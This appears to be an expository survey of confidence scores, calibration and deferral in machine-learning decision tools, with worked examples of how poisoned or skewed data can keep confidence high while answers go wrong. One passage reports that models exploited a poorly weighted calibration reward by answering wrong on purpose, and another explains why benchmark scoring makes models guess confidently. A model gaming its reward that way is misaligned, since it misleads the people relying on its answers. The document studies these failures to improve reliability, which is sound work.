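# Confidence reporting and deferral in machine-learning decision tools under corrupted data

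## Confidence, abstention, deferral and corrupted data

A machine-learning decision tool is software that decides individual cases using patterns learned from past examples. Banks use such tools on loan applications, and hospitals use them on scans. Many of the tools estimate the chance that each answer is right, and the operator sets a rule that sends cases with low estimates to a person. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) describes a diagnostic model that flags a doubtful tumour for a radiologist and a lending model that leaves borderline applications to an analyst. This arrangement lets software handle the many easy cases quickly while people spend their time on the rest.

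Deferral works only if a tool's confidence score falls when its answer is likely to be wrong. Because the score and the answer depend on the same data, bad data can corrupt both, and the tool may then fail to defer when it is wrong. In 2018, Breaking Defense's *Big Bad Data* reported warnings from American intelligence and Army officials that the datasets used for machine learning might be too small, mislabelled or falsified by an enemy.

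### Models and the data they use

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "valid" or "invalid" for an insurance claim. A large language model learns from a large amount of text to continue a passage piece by piece, but an operator can also use it as a classifier by asking it to choose among listed answers. Several companies have offered decision models since September 2026. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Can't Jev Decide?*, define a decision model as one that reads a description of a situation, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for every option in a single pass, without writing any text. Jev, the decision model they tested, comes from TypeSafe AI and takes about 0.2 seconds to answer.

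All of these models depend on training data, calibration data and inputs. The EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 3* text, defines training data as the data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, the internal numbers that turn an input into an output. Input data are what the system receives in use and acts on. Calibration data are cases with known answers that the developer keeps out of training and uses to correct the confidence scores or choose the cut-off for deferral. The Act has no separate term for calibration data. Its closest term is "validation data", which are used to evaluate a trained system and tune the settings that training does not fit. For an insurer, the training data might be ten years of claims with the verdict on each, the calibration data a smaller, separate batch of past claims, and the input a new claim.

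### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score is the probability a tool assigns to its own answer being right. A tool is calibrated if these scores match how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 60% of the days given a 60% chance of rain. A tool is perfectly calibrated if Pr(answer right | confidence = t) = t for every value t that it reports.

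Real tools fall short of perfect calibration, and expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of how far. To compute it, the evaluator groups answers with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group. Suppose a tool gives 600 answers at 95% confidence, of which 570 are right, and 400 answers at 80% confidence, of which 300 are right. The 95% group has no gap. The 80% group is right 75% of the time, a gap of 5 percentage points, and contains 40% of the answers, so the ECE is 0.4 × 5, or 2 percentage points.

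Calibration is a property only of groups of cases. Gopalan and Hu point out that a disease predictor can be well calibrated over a whole population and still be badly calibrated for patients with a particular medical history, because a small group has little effect on the average. Good overall calibration can likewise mask corruption that affects only a few cases.

Deferral also requires ranking, meaning that right answers should get higher confidence than wrong ones. A tool can be perfectly calibrated and have no ranking ability. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 claims are valid, and a tool answers "valid" every time with 90% confidence. It is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is zero. Gopalan and Hu make the general point that a predictor that always reports the average outcome is perfectly calibrated. But an operator who wants to send 200 of the 1,000 claims to a person cannot use the scores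 to choose which ones. A random 200 will contain about 20 of the 100 wrong answers, leaving an error rate of about 10% among the other 800. With perfect ranking, the 100 wrong answers would have the lowest confidence, and deferring just those would leave no errors.

A tool can also rank cases well but be poorly calibrated. Halving all the scores of such a tool, for example, ruins its calibration but keeps the cases in the same order. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) show in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that if a correction preserves the order of the scores, the tool accepts the same cases as before, as long as it accepts the same share of them. They tested corrections on CIFAR-100, a standard set of images in 100 categories. Temperature scaling, the most widely used correction, improved ECE but left the distance from perfect ranking largely unchanged. Averaging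 five separately trained networks, which does reorder the cases, reduced that distance more than any other method they tried.

*Chinese Decision* (2026) compares three models of increasing size. The largest had the highest expected calibration error (ECE) but was the best for deferral, so choosing by ECE alone would have meant picking a worse model for that purpose. After each model dropped the least confident fifth of its hard decisions, accuracy was 92.5%, 93.2% and 94.7%, from smallest to largest. The larger models also kept their lead on a measure that removes the effect of overall accuracy, which shows that they were better at ranking their own errors.

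### Abstention and deferral

The operator acts on a score by picking a threshold. Rabanser and Papernot write the rule with a classifier h, a confidence function g and a threshold τ. For an input x, the tool returns h(x) if g(x) ≥ τ and otherwise returns no answer. They trace the idea to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow on character recognition.

Abstention means giving no answer, while deferral means passing the case to a named alternative, usually a person. After a deferral, that person's mistakes count towards the result, and *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) notes that research on deferral usually models the performance of the expert who takes over. A single product can offer both. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of decision models from Fastino Labs that may choose "I don't know" as an answer to knowledge questions and that defer according to a threshold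 set by the caller.

Two numbers describe how such a rule performs. The acceptance rate is the share of cases the tool decides itself. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases:

- acceptance rate = accepted cases ÷ all cases
- selective risk = wrong answers among accepted cases ÷ accepted cases

Many papers call the acceptance rate "coverage". Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the ranking is good, also lowers the selective risk. The best threshold depends on how harmful a mistake is compared with the value of a person's time. For a given set of answers, the quality of the ranking determines the trade-off between coverage and selective risk. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) includes this point in its definition of the problem.

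On clean data, withholding the least confident answers can greatly reduce the error rate. The model in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) answered 89 of 1,218 test prompts incorrectly, an error rate of 7.31%. Keeping only the most confident 80% of the answers, 975 in total, left 25 errors, a selective risk of 2.56%. The 243 withheld answers included the other 64 errors, and the 427 most confident answers included none.

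### Three kinds of corruption, three points of entry

Data can be missing, skewed or falsified. Missing data are absent fields, records or outcomes. Skewed data misrepresent the cases the tool will meet, or carry wrong labels, without anyone intending harm; when the data a tool meets in use differ from the data its developer built it on, researchers speak of distribution shift. Falsified data are the work of someone who wants a wrong result, and the usual word for the act is poisoning. Each kind can enter through the training data, the calibration data or the input. For the insurer's tool, the nine combinations might look like this:

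| | Training data | Calibration data | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The archive has no record of claims that customers withdrew | Claims still under appeal have no verdict yet | A claim arrives without the repair invoice |
| Skewed | Nearly all the old claims come from cities, and the tool now serves villages | The set-aside claims date from a mild summer, and the storm season has begun | A garage starts sending mileage in kilometres instead of miles |
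| Falsified | Someone plants false records in a public dataset that the developer downloads | An insider marks wrong answers as right, so the scores look better than they are | A claimant attaches a doctored invoice |

Several of these resemble documented cases. The change from miles to kilometres is an example in *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the FBI and other US and foreign agencies. According to the same guidance, gaining enough control over a large public web dataset to poison it costs roughly $1,000 in many instances, and as little as $60 in some. As an example of a falsified input, an Army scientist in the Breaking Defense article described tape on a stop sign that makes a driverless car read it as a yield sign.

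Skew and falsification can look identical in the data because the difference between them is intent. The NSA's rule of thumb is that gradual change suggests natural drift and abrupt change suggests an attack. The rule is rough because an attacker can also alter data gradually.

The effect of corrupted data depends on where it enters. Corrupted training data can change both the tool's answers and its confidence scores for every later case. Corrupted calibration data may leave the answers unchanged and alter only what a score means or where the threshold falls, so that the tool keeps cases it should have deferred. A corrupted input affects one case and does not change the tool, so the tool will still perform well in any test on clean data.

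### One thousand cases

Suppose the insurer's tool reads 1,000 claims. It decides 800 and gets 40 (5%) wrong. It defers the other 200, which are harder, to a person, who gets 30 (15%) wrong. Together they make 70 errors and are right on 93% of the claims. People working alone would make 80 errors, the same 30 on the hard claims and 50 on the rest, and be right on 92%. The combination does better only because the tool makes ten fewer errors than people would on the 800 claims it decides.

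Suppose someone now falsifies 100 of the 800 accepted claims. The tool gets 60 of these wrong, and its confidence in them does not change. It still makes 35 errors on the 700 untouched claims, and the person still makes 30. The total rises to 125 errors and accuracy falls to 87.5%, well below that of people alone if the falsified claims do not fool them. Selective risk more than doubles, from 5% to 11.9%, but no extra claims go to the person and the acceptance rate stays at 80%. An operator watching the acceptance rate and the average confidence would see no change in either.

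Each falsified claim raises the chance of error from 5% to 60%, which adds 0.55 errors on average. Nineteen falsified claims, fewer than 2% of the total, are therefore enough to cancel the ten-error advantage.

If the falsified claims had instead looked odd enough to push the tool's confidence below the threshold, all 100 would have gone to the person. If the person again got 15% of them wrong, the total would be 80 errors.

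| | Decided by the tool (errors) | Deferred to a person (errors) | Total errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0 | 1,000 (80) | 80 | 92% |
| Clean data | 800 (40) | 200 (30) | 70 | 93% |
| 100 claims falsified, confidence unchanged | 800 (95) | 200 (30) | 125 | 87.5% |
| 100 claims falsified, confidence falls below the threshold | 700 (35) | 300 (45) | 80 | 92% |

The same 100 forgeries caused ten extra errors in one case and 55 in the other. The difference depends on whether confidence falls along with accuracy. The central difficulty is that deferral relies on a confidence score that the tool computes from data that may be corrupt, so a forgery that changes the answer may well keep the score high too.

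Confidence sometimes stays high when accuracy falls. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, abstention stopped isolating the easy cases as distribution shift grew stronger, and the classifiers became confidently wrong. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Too Fast to Doubt?*, found that falsified inputs caused decision models to make wrong choices with high confidence, and that a stricter threshold did not screen out these errors.

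The experiment by Yang and colleagues isolates the problem most cleanly, and it involves no attacker. They gave Jev a log of events and asked for a user's current state. They measured ranking with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. When Jev's errors came from misreading the log, AUROC was 0.83, high enough to be useful for deferral. Then they added a one-line summary that left out the latest event. Jev tended to follow the summary even though the full log contradicted it, and AUROC fell to 0.53. In logs with only two updates it was 0.26, meaning that Jev was usually more confident when the stale summary had misled it than when it had not. Deferring low-confidence answers to a person in those cases would have removed right answers more often than wrong ones.

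## How decision tools produce confidence scores

An operator can obtain a confidence score in several ways, and two methods applied to the same model and case may give quite different numbers. None of these methods by itself makes the score reflect how often the tool is right. Training or a later correction has to do that.

### Where the number comes from

A neural-network classifier ends by computing one raw number, a logit, for each category. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

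p_k = exp(z_k) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the logit for category k, and the sum runs over all categories. The network outputs the most probable category, and its probability is the confidence score. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 1 give probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%, so the confidence score is 84.4%. The formula ensures that the probabilities add up to 100%, but not that the network is right 84.4% of the time when it gives that score.

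A developer can also train several networks on the same task, from different random starting points, and compare them. If five networks give a claim probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.55 and 0.40 of being valid, the ensemble's score is their average, 0.74, which is well below the scores of three of the five. Averaging changes the score little when all five agree, so it can change how claims rank against each other, as it did in Rabanser and Papernot's experiment. Using five networks takes five times the computation of using one. Disagreement also reveals only errors that the networks do not share, and five networks that learned from the same mislabelled archive may well agree on a wrong answer.

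A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. If the operator asks for a one-letter answer, the probability of that letter can serve as the confidence score. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) write this score as C = P(y_d | x, y_<d), where x is the input, y_d is the token that states the decision and y_<d is everything the model wrote before it. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) read such probabilities from two open language models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B. They gave each option a one-token code, took the probability of every code in a single pass and rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1.

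The operator can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, point out that a language model has no single probability for an answer, and that its stated probability can differ from its token probability. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), when language models grade other models' answers, their token probabilities are badly overconfident and sensitive to the order of the options. According to a benchmark that Li, He and Li cite, stated probabilities tend to cluster on round values, which leaves few useful levels at which to set a threshold.

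### The Brier score and ECE

The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1 ÷ n) × Σ_i (c_i − y_i)²

For answer i, c_i is the confidence and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. A right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81. If a tool is right with probability p and reports c, its expected score is

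p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term on the right is the penalty for miscalibration, and it is zero only when c = p. The second term depends on how uncertain the answer is, and no choice of c can reduce it. Reporting the true probability therefore gives the best expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

The second term also raises the Brier score when ranking is poor. The insurer's tool that answers "valid" with 90% confidence every time has an ECE of zero but a Brier score of 0.09. A tool that gave 100% confidence to all its right answers and 0% to all its wrong ones would have an ECE and a Brier score of zero.

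ECE in symbols, as Yaldiz and colleagues give it, is

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| ÷ n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

where B_m is the m-th group of answers, or bin, |B_m| is its size, and acc and conf are its accuracy and average confidence. With three bins and 1,000 answers, the calculation might go like this:

| Confidence range | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
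| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 130 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.95 | 450 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points.

That total doesn't reflect that the tool is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two, because the formula drops the sign of each gap. Errors can also cancel inside a bin. Suppose the 200 answers in the lowest bin are 100 at 0.55 confidence, of which 80 are right, and 100 at 0.65, of which 50 are right. The tool is underconfident by 0.25 on the first group and overconfident by 0.15 on the second, and it is more confident in the group it gets wrong more often, yet the gap for the whole bin is still 0.05.

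The evaluator's choice of bins also affects the result. Deußer and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Yaldiz and colleagues put an equal number of answers in each bin, so their figures are not strictly comparable. ECE in its usual form measures calibration only for the option the tool chose. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, objects that this does not test whether the probability of every option is correct, which software needs when it weighs the consequences of several possible actions.

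### Temperature scaling

In 2017 Chuan Guo and three colleagues, in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, popularised a simple repair for overconfident classifiers. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k ÷ T) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j ÷ T)

The developer keeps the network unchanged and picks the T that gives the correct answers in the calibration data the highest overall probability. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities. With T = 2, the logits 4, 2 and 1 from the earlier example give 62.9%, 23.1% and 14.0%, instead of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%.

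Dividing every logit by the same positive number T doesn't change which one is largest, so the network's chosen class and accuracy stay the same. With two classes, the ranking of cases by confidence also stays the same. With more than two, cases with similar scores can swap places, but the effect is usually small, which fits Rabanser and Papernot's finding that the correction barely improved ranking. A single T also cannot correct a tool that is overconfident on city claims and underconfident on village claims, because it shifts confidence in the same direction for both.

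### Why right-or-wrong rewards produce overconfidence

Many language models now go through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model produces an answer, a program gives it 1 point if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

Suppose the evidence in a claim makes "valid" right with probability 0.6. A model that answers "valid" with probability π and "invalid" otherwise earns, on average,

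0.6π + 0.4(1 − π) = 0.4 + 0.2π.

When a model chooses between two answers and gives probability π to one that is right 60% of the time, a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one has an expected value of 0.6π + 0.4(1 − π). This is largest at π = 1, so training on that reward pushes the model towards complete certainty in an answer that is right 60% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on examples with known answers, usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The expected loss is −0.6 log π − 0.4 log(1 − π), which is smallest at π = 0.6. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) makes the general point that a 1-or-0 reward measures accuracy and is not a proper scoring rule, so one should expect an overconfident model.

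In January 2026 Yaldiz and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on three Qwen3 models. They used 500 training examples per task and trained for two tasks, commonsense questions and content moderation. These are the results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, with accuracy first and ECE second, both in percentage points:

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
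|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 67.5 / 29.9 | 68.6 / 7.4 | 73.7 / 24.4 |
| 4 billion | 77.0 / 21.0 | 79.1 / 8.8 | 81.8 / 17.0 |
| 8 billion | 80.5 / 16.8 | 81.3 / 6.0 | 83.8 / 14.8 |

Models trained with reinforcement learning were more accurate but less well calibrated than those trained with supervised fine-tuning. This pattern mostly held on two datasets that the models had not trained on. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell slightly under reinforcement learning, but only because accuracy rose. In the first and last columns, accuracy and ECE always add up to between 97 and 99 points, as they would for a model that reports nearly 100% confidence in every answer.

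The experiment also found a cause that the simple calculation above misses. These models write out their reasoning before they answer. When Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 outputs per question from the untrained models, at least 94% of the outputs gave the final answer a probability above 0.99. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already produces, and these models produced almost no doubtful answers. The researchers then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning that led to the opposite answer. The model switched its answer in more than 92% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The token probability therefore measures how clearly the written reasoning points to an answer, and is a poor indicator of whether the reasoning is sound. Reasoning that starts from a false document would presumably also produce an answer with a probability close to 1.

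One remedy changes the training target for only the answer token. The target is full confidence if the model answered correctly and equal probability for every option if it didn't. This cut the smallest model's expected calibration error (ECE) on CommonsenseQA from 24.4 to 16.0 without reducing its accuracy, but the 4-billion-parameter model lost 2.7 points of accuracy.

### Rewards with a calibration term

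Researchers at MIT changed the reward itself. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* describes their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), in which the model writes a confidence c alongside its answer. The reward is correctness minus the squared gap between confidence and correctness:

- if the answer is right, 1 − (1 − c)²
- if the answer is wrong, −c²

An answer that is right with probability p then earns, on average,

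p[1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)².

The squared term is zero when c = p and positive otherwise, so the model gets the highest reward by reporting p. At p = 0.6, reporting 0.6 gives a reward of 0.36, reporting 0.5 gives 0.35, and reporting 1 gives 0.20. The highest possible reward is p², so the model can also increase its reward by finding answers that are more likely to be right.

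Weighting the calibration penalty too heavily relative to the reward for correctness can encourage deliberately wrong answers. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, consider a reward that multiplies the squared gap by a weight k. An answer with probability p of being correct, reported with confidence p, then earns p − kp(1 − p) on average. If k = 2 and p = 0.25, that is −0.125, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero earns 0. They prove that a weight of 1 or less removes this incentive, and they found models exploiting it on real datasets when the reward allowed it. Rewarding calibration alone creates the same incentive.

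With a 7-billion-parameter model, the MIT team reduced calibration error by up to 90% without losing accuracy, in tests that included six datasets the model had not trained on. They also found that ordinary reinforcement learning worsened calibration, whereas Yaldiz and colleagues found that calibration was poor before training and changed little. The results may differ because the MIT team measured stated confidence and Yaldiz and colleagues measured token probability. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) raises doubts about getting both benefits from one reward. It reports that the training updates that improve accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration, and it uses separate rewards for the reasoning tokens and the confidence tokens. This is consistent with the algebra, which describes the best possible end point but gives little indication of whether training will reach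 it.

### Jev and other decision models

A request to Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, can contain several questions. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* lists three question types:

- Choice picks one option from a list and returns a probability for each.
- Score rates the situation on an ordered scale and returns a probability for each level.
- Noul returns the probability that a statement is true.

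Choice and Score answers also include a number labelled "confidence". Deußer and colleagues give the formula from Jev's documentation as (K × p_max − 1) ÷ (K − 1), where K is the number of options and p_max is the highest probability. With four options and a highest probability of 0.7, the "confidence" is 0.6. This number is not the probability of being right, so an operator who wants a confidence score in the ordinary sense can use the highest probability instead.

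In the founder's announcement, *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026) says that Jev's training method, Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions (RLCD), aims at accurate probabilities rather than human approval or right answers alone. *Narrow Decision Models* notes that the details are not public, but describes an open imitation that picks an option at random according to the model's own probabilities. The reward is 1 minus the option's probability if the option is right, and minus that probability if it is wrong. An option with a probability of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.1 when right and −0.9 when wrong. On average, these rewards move the model toward a lower Brier score, summed over all the options. Whether TypeSafe does something similar is unknown.

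OpenAI's Decisions API, which became generally available on 22 October 2026, runs on the company's existing GPT-6 Luna model (OpenAI, *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*, 2026). OpenAI changed how Luna runs to make it faster and did not train a separate decision model (智东西, *OpenAI给GPT-6装上“快脑”！100毫秒做决策，API全面开放*, 2026). Some answers that used to take one to three seconds now take 0.1 to 0.18 seconds. The question types closely match Jev's. OpenAI's model costs 10 cents per million input tokens, against 4.2 cents for Jev, and also accepts images (Willison, *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, 2026).

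Microsoft's Decision-1 answers the same three types of question. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested 14 decision models, including Decision-1, on picking the better of two responses. Decision-1 had an ECE of 0.039. The 14 models ranged from 0.019 for a newer version of Jev to 0.132 for Cloudflare's Clef, so a decision model is not necessarily well calibrated. Four configurations of ordinary language models, which stated a probability with their verdict, ranged from 0.038 to 0.087, and the best of these was about as well calibrated as Decision-1.

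In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Saha (2026) tested OpenAI's product and five others on 100 logs from an apartment-leasing agent. People had marked each log as passing or failing, and OpenAI's scores separated the two groups best. This is evidence that the scores rank logs well on one small task, but it doesn't show whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% probability.

### Jev's probabilities under test

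Almeida claims that Jev is fast and cheap, that it "can't" hallucinate and that all its answers come with calibrated probabilities. Deußer and colleagues tested version 1.13 with 346,009 requests on 37 public datasets, ranging from sentiment and customer requests to exam questions and moderation. Their results supported the claims about speed and price, as the requests took 0.36 seconds on average and cost $9.15 in total. The claim about hallucination is true in the narrow sense that Jev cannot return anything outside the operator's list. It can still pick the wrong item, as it did for about a fifth of the messages it had to sort into 77 banking topics.

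Almeida's announcement uses "calibrated" to mean that higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. This describes ranking, for which the evidence is good. On the banking messages, accuracy was 79.7% over all answers and 96.3% over the most confident half.

Calibration varied with the question type. For Choice questions, ECE was 0.028 over 279,925 answers from 22 datasets. Three large datasets supplied 63% of those answers, and the average ECE was 0.061 when every dataset was weighted equally. Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets, mostly where its accuracy was low. On a set of short messages labelled by emotion, it was right 58.5% of the time and ECE reached 0.279.

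Noul probabilities were slightly too low on single yes-or-no questions, averaging 0.465 when the true share of "yes" was 0.518. When one request covered many labels, most of them rare, the probabilities were far too high, averaging 0.209 when the true share was 0.041. Jev answers each question separately, so it cannot use the fact that only one or two of the 28 emotions usually apply to a message.

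The comparison with ordinary language models weakens the case for special training. Averaged over 33 datasets, ECE was 0.074 for Jev and 0.075 for Qwen, whose probabilities were taken directly from its tokens. Gemma, a much smaller model, was far worse at 0.184. Some of Jev's results may also reflect memorised questions. On MMLU, a well-known set of exam questions, Jev did better on subjects that need calculation than on the rest, although it writes no working and TypeSafe lists arithmetic as a weakness. Qwen and Gemma both did worse on those subjects. Deußer and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that Jev met the questions in training, in which case its calibration on MMLU is a poor guide to its calibration on new questions.

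Benchmarks like these record only whether an answer was right, not how likely it was to be. Porcedda avoided this limitation by writing 365 test items, based on 92 problems, whose correct probabilities follow from the information given. An item might state the probability outright, give counts or require Bayes' rule. He asked Jev each question ten times in each format and measured how far its average probability was from the correct one.

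| Question type | ECE (Deußer and colleagues) | Average distance from the correct probability (Porcedda) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | 0.028 | 0.236 |
| Noul, single question | 0.052 | 0.082 |
| Noul, one question per label | 0.168 | – |
| Score | – | 0.114 |

Choice performs best on the benchmark questions and worst on Porcedda's items, probably because most benchmark questions have a clear answer, so a format that exaggerates the leading option does little harm there. Porcedda's items are uncertain by design, and on them Choice tended to return a very high probability of "true" whenever the correct probability was 0.5 or more. Noul did much better on the same items, so weak arithmetic cannot explain this.

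His explanation is that Jev has a third, hidden answer, "uncertain", and that Choice drops it and scales up the other two. A correction based on this idea cut the average distance from 0.236 to 0.120, though he fitted it to the same dataset. In his example decision, an error carries a loss of 100 and deferral a loss of 45. Choice's raw probability of 0.632 for "true" implies an expected loss of 36.8 from acting on it, which is lower than the loss from deferral, so the software acts. The corrected probability is about 0.40, which raises the expected loss to about 60 and makes acting on "true" the worst available option.

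Li, He and Li checked Jev's probabilities against one another, which requires no correct answers. They took 160 texts, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies, and asked in separate requests whether each label was right and whether it was not right. The two probabilities should add up to 1. Over 480 pairs, Jev's sums differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times what its random variation between identical requests would produce. Qwen's sums differed by 0.293 with token probabilities and by 0.122 with stated ones. Jev's probabilities for the three labels should also add up to 1, but their average total was 1.14.

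TypeSafe does not guarantee that separate answers will agree in this way. Jev did better on average than the language model under either method, but its inconsistencies were largest where it was uncertain, which is where a deferral threshold usually sits. In 32 of the 480 pairs, Jev put a statement and its negation on the same side of 0.5, so software using that cut-off would have accepted both or rejected both. A threshold tuned for "is this claim valid?" may not work for "is this claim invalid?".

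## When to abstain and when to defer to a person

The right rule for acting on a confidence score depends on whether the tool abstains or defers to a person. If it abstains, the operator weighs the risk of an error against the harm of having no answer. If it defers, the operator also considers how likely the person is to make an error.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs c. An answer that is right with probability p has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the best answer is the most probable one, with an expected cost of 1 − p_max. Abstaining is cheaper when

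c < 1 − p_max, which is the same as p_max < 1 − c.

This is Chow's rule, and its threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. In Porcedda's example, an error loses 100 and deferral loses 45, so c is 0.45 and the threshold is 0.55. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) uses a version of the rule in which the cost can vary from case to case, so an insurer could set a higher threshold for a burnt-down factory than for a stolen bicycle.

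With c = 0.1, the tool should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. An answer with a probability of 0.95 has an expected loss of 0.05, so the tool gives it. At 0.80 the expected loss is 0.20, so the tool abstains. The exact probability makes no difference as long as it stays on the same side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this point to argue that a tool can follow the rule without estimating every probability precisely.

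Errors in reported confidence can cause large losses when they cross the threshold for answering. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of c = 0.1. If the tool reports 0.95 for a group of claims but is right on only 70% of them, it answers with an expected loss of 0.30 per claim, when abstaining would have lost 0.10. Underconfidence does less damage here. If the tool reports 0.85 when the true probability is 0.97, it abstains at a loss of 0.10, when answering would have had an expected loss of 0.03. Compared with the better choice, abstaining needlessly adds at most 0.10 per case, while answering when the tool should abstain can add up to 0.90.

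Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) describes work in which Fumera and colleagues found that the rule performed poorly when the probability estimates had large errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds would help an insurer whose tool is overconfident only when it answers "valid".

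### The risk-acceptance curve

An operator can also choose a threshold by measuring what each one would have done on past cases with known answers. Plotting the selective risk at every acceptance rate gives the risk-acceptance curve, which most papers call the risk-coverage curve. For the insurer's 1,000 claims, five points on the curve might be:

| Threshold | Claims accepted | Errors among them | Selective risk | Errors + 0.1 × claims withheld |
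|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 400 | 4 | 1.0% | 64 |
| 0.94 | 600 | 12 | 2.0% | 52 |
| 0.80 | 800 | 40 | 5.0% | 60 |
| 0.65 | 900 | 70 | 7.8% | 80 |
| 0.50 | 1,000 | 115 | 11.5% | 115 |

An operator who can tolerate a selective risk of 5% would choose 0.80, the lowest threshold in the table that meets the limit. An operator whose staff can handle only 100 claims would choose 0.65. If abstaining costs a tenth as much as an error, the last column gives the total cost, which is lowest at 0.94. With the same cost ratio, Chow's rule would set the threshold at 0.90, between the two rows with the lowest total cost.

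Choosing from the curve requires good ranking but not calibration, because the operator reads the error rate from past cases rather than from the scores. Future cases must also resemble the past ones. The estimated error rate can be rough, because a count of 12 errors could easily have been 7 or 17 in another sample of the same size.

The curve also allows fair comparisons between tools that abstain at different rates. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. Of all questions, the first answers 4.95% correctly and 0.05% wrongly, while the second answers 72% correctly and 8% wrongly. These figures don't show which model abstains better, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions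 it was most confident about. A comparison therefore has to hold the acceptance rate fixed.

### Why language models guess

A language model can abstain by writing "I don't know", but the usual tests don't reward it for doing so. Under right-or-wrong scoring, "I don't know" earns zero points and a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Developers who optimise for such scores end up with models that guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is why models still state falsehoods confidently after training meant to prevent it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

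The remedy they propose is a penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k and "I don't know" earns 0, then answering earns p − k(1 − p) on average. This is positive when p > k ÷ (1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set

k ÷ (1 + k) = t, which gives k = t ÷ (1 − t).

The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.) This is Chow's rule with t = 1 − c. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating t in each question's instructions, so that one model could adapt to every threshold and developers would not have to guess which one a test uses. *Nature* published a version of the argument in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

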